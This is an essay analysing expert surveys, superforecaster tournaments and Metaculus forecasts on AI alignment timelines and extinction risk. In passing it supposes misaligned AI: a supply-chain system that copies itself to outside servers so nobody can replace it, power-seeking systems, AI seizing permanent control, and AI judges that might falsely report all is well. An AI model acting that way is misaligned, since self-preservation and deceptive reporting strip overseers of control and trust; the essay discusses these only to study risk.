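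Two questions concerned whether people will be able to find out why an AI system does what it does. This matters for alignment because a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons may stop behaving well when its circumstances change. For one, 912 respondents estimated how likely it is that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a particular choice. To meet this standard, the AI must explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way humans can understand, even if the decision itself is wrong. Only 20% of respondents gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10% to 40% chance.

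For 2043, the median respondent saw an even chance that *at least some* leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The 2028 question was about *typical* leading systems, which is a harder condition to meet. That difference, rather than fifteen years of expected progress, could account for some or all of the rise from "unlikely" to "even chance." A system could also explain its actions truthfully without being aligned, for example by accurately reporting that it is pursuing a goal its developers never wanted.

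Respondents agreed more about whether society should prioritize AI safety research more highly. In 2023, 70% wanted it to have more or much more priority than it had at the time, compared with 69% in 2022 and about half in 2016. Only 8% wanted it to have less. One reader of the online commentary suggested that someone might want less because safety work could fail to improve safety and instead strengthen lobbying for harmful policies.

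The 70% is compatible with the 31% who thought alignment more valuable to work on than other AI problems. The survey defined safety research very broadly, as any AI research aimed primarily at reducing risks, including policy research and work on the interpretability of algorithms. Someone could want much more of that and care little about Russell's problem. The two questions also used different baselines. A researcher who thinks alignment is exactly as valuable as computer vision, but sees a hundred times as many people working on vision, has good reason to want more people working on alignment.

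### Why a difficulty rating does not give a date

We can't convert "57% say harder" into a number of years, because "harder" has no unit. A problem that takes 11 years and one that takes 300 are both harder than one that takes 10.

AI Impacts also did not say which other AI problems respondents should compare alignment with, and those problems could take very different amounts of time to solve. When the same survey asked how long it would take before AI could do each of 39 tasks, the combined forecasts were under ten years for most of them, 17 years for wiring a new house, and 27 years for the slowest. Two respondents could both answer "harder" and mean very different things if one had a ten-year problem in mind and the other a 27-year problem.

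Even a precise ratio of difficulty would leave the date open, because the time a problem takes depends on how many people work on it. In the simplest model,

years needed = work required / number of researchers

where the work is measured in researcher-years. Suppose a typical AI problem requires 10,000 researcher-years and has 1,000 people on it, so that it takes ten years. Alignment requires three times as much work, or 30,000 researcher-years. With 300 researchers it would take a century, and with 10,000 it would take three years, less than a third of the time needed for the easier problem. The model is generous in assuming that extra people always help, but the direction is right. If society did what 70% of respondents want and gave safety research more priority, alignment would come sooner without becoming any easier.

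Comparing alignment with other problems also doesn't show changes that affect all of them. If AI tools made all AI research five times as fast, alignment would be as hard relative to the other problems as before, and researchers would have no reason to change their answers. The figure could therefore have stayed at 57% in 2022 and 2023 even if the date for solving alignment had moved much closer.

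Two respondents could both expect HLMI in 2047 and both answer "much harder", yet expect alignment to be solved decades apart. One might think alignment needs an enormous amount of research but expect thousands of human-level AI systems to do most of it reliably, and so expect a solution in 2049, two years after HLMI. The other might think people will have to check every step themselves, and so expect a solution in 2087, 40 years after HLMI.

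A third respondent could answer "much harder" and still expect alignment to be solved before HLMI. HLMI requires machines to master every task, which could take longer than solving alignment even if alignment is harder than any single task.

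## Forecasts of whether alignment will be solved in time

A few smaller surveys and forecasting questions cover whether alignment will be solved by a deadline, which difficulty ratings cannot show. People are pessimistic when the deadline is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and more hopeful when it is 2070.

### Whether aligned systems will be much harder to build

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that breaks the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises. The report is about AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works in the world. Carlsmith calls such a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways its developers did not intend.

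The alignment premise is that an aligned system of this kind will be much harder to build than a misaligned one that people would still want to release. Suppose a company trains two AI systems to run its supply chain. Both do well in trials, but one of them, once in charge, would copy itself to outside servers so that nobody could replace it. If the premise is true, the dangerous system will be much easier to build than the safe one.

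Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate each premise. They worked alone at first, then challenged one another as a team, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares their medians with the report's original estimates:

| Premise (each assumes that those above it are true) | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
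|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible by 2070 | 80% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 58% | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 25% | 65% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 5% | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| All six premises are true | 1% | 5% |

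The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment but far more optimistic about what would follow if it failed. Multiplying their medians in the first three rows gives about a 42% chance that, by 2070, people will be able to build such AI, strongly want to, and find the aligned kind much harder to build, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%.

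The 58% is not the probability that alignment will come after dangerous AI, because "much harder", like the ESPAI difficulty ratings, doesn't measure time. The premise could be true even after a reliable alignment method exists, if that method makes a system ten times as expensive to build.

### Whether researchers will finish before AGI

AE Studio, a company that favours neglected approaches to alignment, asked about 125 alignment researchers whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports that they generally thought it was not. According to an open letter from the company, fewer than one in ten expected today's methods to succeed in time.

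Those researchers were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they had predicted their colleagues would be. Someone can also deny that *current* research is on track and still expect a new approach to work. The survey measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities, so a researcher who gave alignment a 40% chance and one who gave it 1% could have ticked the same box.

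AE Studio found its respondents by posting on two online forums. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The company also has a stake in the result, since it cites the finding as a reason to pursue the neglected approaches it works on.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build a track record, have estimated the probability that researchers will solve the *control problem* before "weak" AGI exists. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI safe, such as restricting what a system can do, so it should be easier to solve than alignment alone. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* (2022), an essay based on the site's forecasts, reports that users gave this a 10% chance in April 2022. By September 2024 Metaculus showed 1%. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* gives a median of 1% and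 a mean of 4.5% among 212 forecasters, figures that date from 2025 at the latest.

Much of the fall probably reflects a shorter deadline. In April 2022 users expected weak AGI around 2037, about 15 years away, and in September 2024 they expected it in April 2028, about three and a half years away. A 10% chance over 15 years is about 0.7% per year. At that rate, the chance over three and a half years would be

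1 − 0.9^(3.5/15) ≈ 2.4%

The drop from 10% to 2.4% can therefore be explained without any new pessimism about alignment research. Only the remaining drop to 1% requires it, and a difference that small may mean very little.

Weak AGI is also an easier milestone than HLMI. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass several tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy, including a conversation in which it passes for human. A system could pass all of these tests without being able to cause a catastrophe.

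### What people expect if alignment is late

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, most of them at a handful of organisations including OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and the chance that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies, with a median of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second. The means were about 30% and 40%, and individual answers ranged from 2% to 98%.

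The research question compares our future with one in which humanity makes a huge effort. Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers with the equivalent of 200 years to work on safety before AGI arrives. Someone who thinks even this effort would fail should give a low answer to the research question and a high one to the question about unintended goals.

One respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the difference. Developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, safety might reduce capability so much that competitors skip it, or no solution might exist. In the first two cases, disaster could happen after alignment is solved, and in the third, alignment is never solved. All three count towards the 66%, so we could not infer the length of the gap between dangerous AI and aligned AI even from a very high answer.

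Respondents also read "drastically less" in different ways. One pointed out that the phrase could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that could have been even better. The medians are therefore hard to compare with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070.

People who already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply, but the respondents were less worried than Bensinger expected. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) gave a figure above 10% on the survey's similar question about research. As in the AE Studio survey, an insider had overestimated the field's pessimism.

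The Metaculus forecasts suggest that many people expect things to go well even if alignment is late. In April 2022, when users gave a 10% chance to solving the control problem before AGI, they also gave a 59% chance that superintelligent AI, if it arrived, would lead to a positive future. Suppose every future with an early solution turns out well. The other 90% of futures must then supply the remaining 49 percentage points, so the chance of a good outcome without an early solution is at least

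(0.59 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 54%

This calculation is rough, because different people may have answered the two questions. Still, these forecasters apparently thought the world could miss the deadline and avoid disaster. They may have expected a solution soon after AGI, or expected the world to manage without one for a long time.

### How anyone would know that alignment is solved

A forecasting question needs an event that an organiser can check. There is no agreed test for whether alignment is solved, so question writers rely on announcements, panels and opinion.

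In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. A Metaculus user soon opened the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a deadline of the end of June 2027 (NMorrison, 2023). OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and the forecast stood at 1% in mid-2026. The question covers only what OpenAI announces, and OpenAI could announce success and be wrong, or another laboratory could solve the problem first.

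*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how useful such questions are for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A question's *value of information* is how far its answer would be expected to shift someone's forecast, given how likely each answer is. A question about an event that would shift the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. A small group of sceptical superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The one about OpenAI's alignment effort scored highest, but its answer would resolve only about 0.28% of their uncertainty about extinction.

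Participants in the study estimated the probability that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070. To count as one, a system had to score well on a broad academic exam and on programming problems, do well on the best available alignment tests, and be considered aligned by surveyed experts. Eight sceptical superforecasters put the probability at 34%, and six experts who were worried about AI put it at 46%, so both groups thought it more likely than not that such a system would exist by 2070.

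"No aligned AGI" could mean that every AGI is unaligned or that no AGI exists. The experts and superforecasters seem to have read it differently. On average, the experts said that the absence of aligned AGI would make extinction about 1.5 times as likely, while the superforecasters said it would make extinction somewhat less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built AGI.

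That inference looks weaker now, because the exam and programming requirements are modest by 2026 standards. If AI systems meet them easily, the question is almost entirely about alignment. But the study included only six people from one camp and eight from the other, so it is only weak evidence of what either camp thinks.

The experts rated this question more informative than any other, while the superforecasters rated it much less informative.

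Panels also have problems. Another question in the study would have relied on the leaders of six alignment organisations to judge, in 2030, how much their own organisations' research had reduced the risk. One of the six, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions, leaves some answers to the best estimate of a "resolution council" without specifying what the council should look for.

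In a small prediction market, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, traders bet on whether leading researchers and leading AI systems will agree on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. Its creator plans to decide the outcome mainly by asking three leading AI systems. If those systems were misaligned, they might have good reason to say everything was fine.

Any of these methods can give the wrong date. Suppose researchers find a reliable alignment technique in 2034, but a panel doesn't trust it until 2040. The recorded date would be six years late. A panel could also approve a technique in 2034 that fails on a stronger system in 2036, and so record alignment as solved when it wasn't.

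A direct technical test for misalignment would be better, but inventing one may be almost as hard as solving alignment. A commenter on *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* argues that a good test would need far better tools for seeing inside AI systems, and that research on those tools would probably also produce ways to align the systems. We might therefore get the test at about the same time as the solution, too late to help forecast it.

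There may be no single moment when alignment is solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a waning belief that developers must get alignment right the first time. It quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks they can fail many times, learn from it and still be fine, partly because he expects no new model to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. On this view, developers might keep each generation of AI safe with fixes that need replacing for the next. A forecaster who agreed could predict that alignment will never be "solved" and still expect no catastrophe.

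### Why "before AGI" doesn't give a number of years

Even a perfect test would leave a problem with the deadline. If AGI marks the capability date, then asking whether alignment will come before AGI is asking whether the gap is negative. Three imaginary forecasters could agree on that and disagree about everything else:

| Forecaster | Solved before AGI | Solved within 2 years after AGI or earlier | Solved within 20 years after AGI or earlier |
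|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 99% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 60% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Forecaster A expects a gap of less than two years, B expects one of many years, and C expects one that lasts at least a generation and perhaps forever. Yet all three give the same 1% answer when asked whether alignment will be solved before AGI.

The Metaculus question on the control problem has this weakness. According to the 2022 essay, it resolves as "no" even if researchers find a solution after AGI but before superintelligence. That hardly seemed to matter then, because users expected superintelligence about six months after AGI. The site's forecast for this interval, on a question posted by casens (2021), had grown to 32.6 months by October 2025. In mid-2026 it was 28.1 months, with the middle half of the forecast running from 8 to 117 months. A solution found in that period could come in time to prevent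 the worst disasters, but the question would still resolve as "no".

Adding the median forecast interval between weak AGI and superintelligence to the median date for weak AGI may give a date for superintelligence that is much too early, because different people answered the questions and the interval forecast has a long upper tail. In mid-2026 the date for weak AGI was September 2027, which would put superintelligence in January 2030. That is ten months before the date the same Metaculus page gave for a more demanding kind of general AI, November 2030, even though a true superintelligence would also qualify as that kind of general AI.

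Whether alignment is solved before AGI arrives depends partly on what counts as AGI. If weak AGI arrives in 2027, alignment is solved in 2029 and dangerous AI arrives in 2031, then alignment comes too late for the Metaculus deadline, which is weak AGI, but two years before dangerous AI. The definition can also change forecasts a great deal. In the Good Judgment project, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the kind of AI in Carlsmith's report would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ but doubts that they differ enough to explain such different probabilities.

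Forecasters could estimate the missing years if asked for the chance of a solution within two, ten and thirty years of a clearly defined dangerous system. AI Impacts already uses this format to ask how soon progress would accelerate after HLMI. Metaculus could also ask whether the control problem will be solved before superintelligence. If users gave that a 40% chance, and still gave a 1% chance to a solution before weak AGI, their forecasts would imply a 39% chance of a solution between weak AGI and superintelligence.

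## How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked and what it found about AI

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether months of debate would bring superforecasters and subject experts closer to agreement on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The two groups were still far apart on AI when the tournament ended.

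### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants. They must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, because 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two numbers the other way round.

The experts typically studied one of the threats at a university, research laboratory or think tank. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Someone who wrote about AI policy could therefore qualify without having trained a model. About 30 AI experts answered the main AI questions. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of all the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long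 worried about AI.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and had a last chance to change its mind.

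Each participant forecast the main catastrophes and received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a total of 59 questions. The institute has since counted 172, presumably because many questions had several deadlines.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, says participants wrote more than five million words. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

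### How to score a forecast for 2100

For deadlines after 2030, the organisers used a version of reciprocal scoring in which each participant gave their own forecast and predicted the answers of both the superforecasters and the experts.

Here are three imaginary participants forecasting the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The real medians turned out to be 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The penalty is the squared distance from each median in percentage points, added together:

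| Participant | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 1% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Eli | 10% | 10% | 10% | 141.5 |
| Fay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.1 |

Dana's penalty is (1 − 0.38)² + (4 − 3)² ≈ 1.4. Her own forecast of 10% doesn't enter the calculation, so she can disagree with everyone and still score well, but she has no direct financial reason to get that forecast right. The method rewards her for predicting what other people will conclude, in the hope that people who are good at this also judge the world well.

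In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe how the method could fail. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could do serious research and agree on 500 million, do a quick search and agree on 100 million, or all write zero. Once everyone expects a lazy answer, nobody gains by working harder. But if one of the three is known to always do the research, the other two can win only by doing it too. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with a reputation for taking forecasting seriously.

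Private knowledge is another difficulty. A participant who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the people they are predicting haven't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Sharing works for a fact that anyone could look up and pass on, but it works less well for an AI researcher's experience-based judgment of what the next systems will be able to do.

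Some evidence supports reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or no accuracy scoring. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. It is unknown whether this carries over to forecasts for 2100.

### The forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction

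The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| By the end of | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
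| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as high. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters thought about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and experts about 25%. Ratios of medians are rough, but the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction.

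The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. At one point in the interview, Karger quotes 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, but they are the extinction figures for all causes.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record to work from, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher estimates for every risk. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile civilisation is rather than about AI.

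Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their estimate for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters thought the risk from AI was neglected even though they estimated it to be low.

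### When they expected advanced AI

The tournament defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass for human in a demanding two-hour conversation, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median forecast for such a system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered, though the median for experts of all kinds was also 2046.

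The 2022 ESPAI date for HLMI was also 2060, but HLMI is much harder to achieve than a system that passes the tournament's four tests. The superforecasters therefore expected slower progress than the AI researchers did.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The five AI experts who answered gave 9%, 46% and 87% for the same dates.

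A survey after the tournament produced much longer timelines. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts 20%. The stricter definition explains some of the difference, but some of the answers were also inconsistent. The median superforecaster put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so consistent answers would have made the 2100 median at least as high. The inconsistency was larger among the AI experts, who gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

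The same survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The top row covers only people who also took the later survey, so its figures are a little lower than the tournament's. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters', but six times on the assumption that AGI would arrive. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived, not whether it would arrive.

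The two groups also seem to have placed the danger at different times. By 2100, at least thirty years would have passed since AGI, yet the superforecasters' estimate for a century later was three times as high, while the experts' was barely higher. Superforecasters may have expected dangerous AI to remain unaligned for a very long time, or AGI to become dangerous only slowly. These two questions did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, so some of the later risk could come from other threats.

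### How little people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side shifted the other's views much in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, despite financial incentives to persuade others.

Superforecasters moved closer to one another on AI timelines during the tournament. The standard deviation of their forecast dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. With only nine experts, one or two people could have caused that rise.

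Estimates within each group differ by far more than the eightfold gap between the two medians. In the individual answers, which the institute has published, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts' answers range from around one in a thousand to near certainty.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they would get no feedback on their forecasts for 2100 any time soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. But the lack of feedback applies equally to sceptics. Also, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only around 2050 should give ordinary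 forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

### Good predictors of others gave lower risks

Participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

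Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters had a head start because they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Their better scores are a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who understand others well are also better at judging the distant future, but this familiarity is a more ordinary explanation for the scores.

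The scoring rule could also favour people with low estimates. In the earlier example, Eli and Fay make the same mistake of assuming that everyone agrees with them, but Fay's penalty is far smaller because her estimate and the real medians are all close to zero. If the tournament measured distance in percentage points, as the example does, worried people who projected their views onto others would have scored much worse than unworried people who did the same. A score based on ratios would not have this bias.

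The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no such link between risk estimates and accuracy on the questions that have since resolved.

### Which questions concern alignment

Most of the AI questions were about capabilities or their effects on the economy:

| Subject of the question | What the answer bears on |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Capability, alignment, control and misuse, all combined |
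| The date of advanced AI, and whether Bostrom affirms AGI | The capability date, roughly |
| Scores on AI tests, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, bestselling books written by AI | Progress on particular skills |
| Computing power and money spent on the largest training runs | What developers put into AI |
| Economic growth above 15% in one year | Possibly the speed of change after AGI |
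| Employment, and software's share of the American economy | How widely people use AI |

None of these questions are about when researchers will know how to align AI, whether developers will keep control of a particular system, or how long it will take to get from AGI to much stronger AI. The first group comes closest to alignment, but it also counts disasters with other causes, such as a nuclear war started by a general who trusts a faulty AI system.

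The question about economic growth comes closest to measuring the speed of progress after AGI. Karger describes it as one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions, with AI experts giving a 25% probability by 2100 and superforecasters 2% to 3%. But only a handful of AI experts answered it during the tournament. When 23 AI experts answered it in the later survey, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. Even a reliable growth forecast wouldn't establish how fast AI would progress, since AI could improve very quickly while factories, laws and customers adapted slowly.

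The tournament's definitions of catastrophe and extinction also exclude an outcome that matters a great deal for alignment, in which AI systems take permanent control of the world but leave most people alive. When a reader asked under Hadshar's post why the organisers had not included such outcomes, the reply was that deaths were probably easier to define.

### What participants wrote about alignment

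Each team summarised its members' reasons for their forecasts, and Hadshar collects the main arguments. These arguments show that participants discussed alignment, although they never had to forecast a date for it.

The optimists expected the field of AI safety to keep growing. One team noted that it had become popular and might well produce breakthroughs, and that forecasters tend to underestimate defences against new threats. Another team expected people to build in fail-safes or use some AI systems to check others.

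The pessimists replied that safety research was falling behind. One participant cited an earlier forecasting contest in which forecasters underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety. Others thought that developers might get only a few attempts to align a powerful system, especially if it improved quickly, and that companies pursuing profit would take risks with everyone else's lives.

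Many arguments were about what would happen if alignment failed. Some participants expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and to regulate it once the danger became clear. Others expected people to give AI control of important systems because it would run them more efficiently, and expected armed forces to do the same because they wanted faster decisions.

Probably the most common argument against extinction was that killing nearly everyone is very hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes with no outside contact. A hostile AI would have little reason to hunt them down, just as people have no reason to exterminate every raccoon. Someone who found this convincing could be certain that alignment would fail and still put the probability of extinction well below 1%. The catastrophe forecast is therefore somewhat better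 evidence of a forecaster's confidence in alignment than the extinction forecast, which is poor evidence of it when low.

Karger warns that research assistants condensed an enormous amount of text, so these summaries partly reflect the assistants' judgement. The summaries show which arguments people made, but not how many people believed each one.

### What critics said about the debate

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the participants had really engaged with the case for AI risk. He thought many of them may never have encountered it before, and a couple of months' discussion alongside dozens of other questions seemed to him too little to absorb it. The result still led him to lower his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

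Some participants had similar complaints. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many topics. He wanted to focus on when AGI would become dangerous if it were not aligned, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met saw recent progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look more closely. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand causality.

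In comments under Hadshar's post, another participant estimated that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Someone else saw people give an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. A third participant was more positive and said most of the best discussions came in the later stages, which many people never reached. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

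The format may have made persuasion harder. Participants argued mostly in written comments, often with long delays between replies. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Damien Laird wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements in depth, and doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated topics.

The reading material may also have influenced the answers. One of Hadshar's readers noticed that the background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median of 3% was not far from that, but the superforecasters' median was much lower. A participant whose estimate was 22% suspected that others had been afraid to go above the 10% given by the philosopher Toby Ord because they saw it as the highest respectable answer.

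## How the choice of experts and the wording of questions change the answers

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. By spring 2026, the two groups nearly agreed. On the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

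The institute recruited different experts for LEAP and wrote a different question. Either change can move a forecast by more than the few years that may separate dangerous AI from aligned AI.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must agree that it exists, so the forecast dates include some time for people to be convinced.

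The year 2050 also rests on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave a 75% chance that, in that case, it would arrive by 2065. Without the assumption, the probabilities are lower:

- AGI by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- AGI by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance of AGI reaches 50% about halfway between those dates, around 2057. The ESPAI dates for HLMI already allow for the possibility that it never comes, so 2057 is the fairer comparison. Quoting LEAP's 2050 without its condition makes AGI look about seven years closer than the experts forecast.

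### Whether the tournament recruited unusual experts

Many of the tournament's experts had been to effective altruism meetups. For LEAP, the institute recruited prominent computer scientists and economists, staff of AI companies, and policy specialists. Ordinary experts may agree with superforecasters, and the earlier disagreement may have come from recruiting people who were already worried.

This explanation mostly fails for timelines, because the superforecasters' date for AGI moved further than the experts' did, and the choice of experts cannot have changed the superforecasters' answers. Their date moved 13 years earlier, even though LEAP defines AGI more strictly than the tournament did. The experts' date moved four years later, which the stricter definition alone could explain. However, LEAP's 60 superforecasters are not necessarily the people who took part in 2022.

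LEAP's panelists moved the same way over a shorter time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, cutting the gap between the two groups by about half.

An expert's profession seems to have little effect on their answers. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

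People can agree about dates and still disagree about danger, so the risk estimates need a separate comparison:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| College graduates surveyed alongside the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
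| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The ESPAI median is higher than that of the tournament's experts, which suggests that those experts were not much more worried than AI researchers in general. The comparison is loose, because the ESPAI question also covers disempowerment and its respondents spent minutes rather than months on the survey. Still, nothing here suggests that a more typical group of AI researchers would have agreed with the superforecasters, whose estimates were also well below those of the college graduates.

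### People who work on AI safety

The 25% comes from a survey of people attending a 2026 summit on existential risk, most of them prominent in AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median date for AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. One respondent would have named a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

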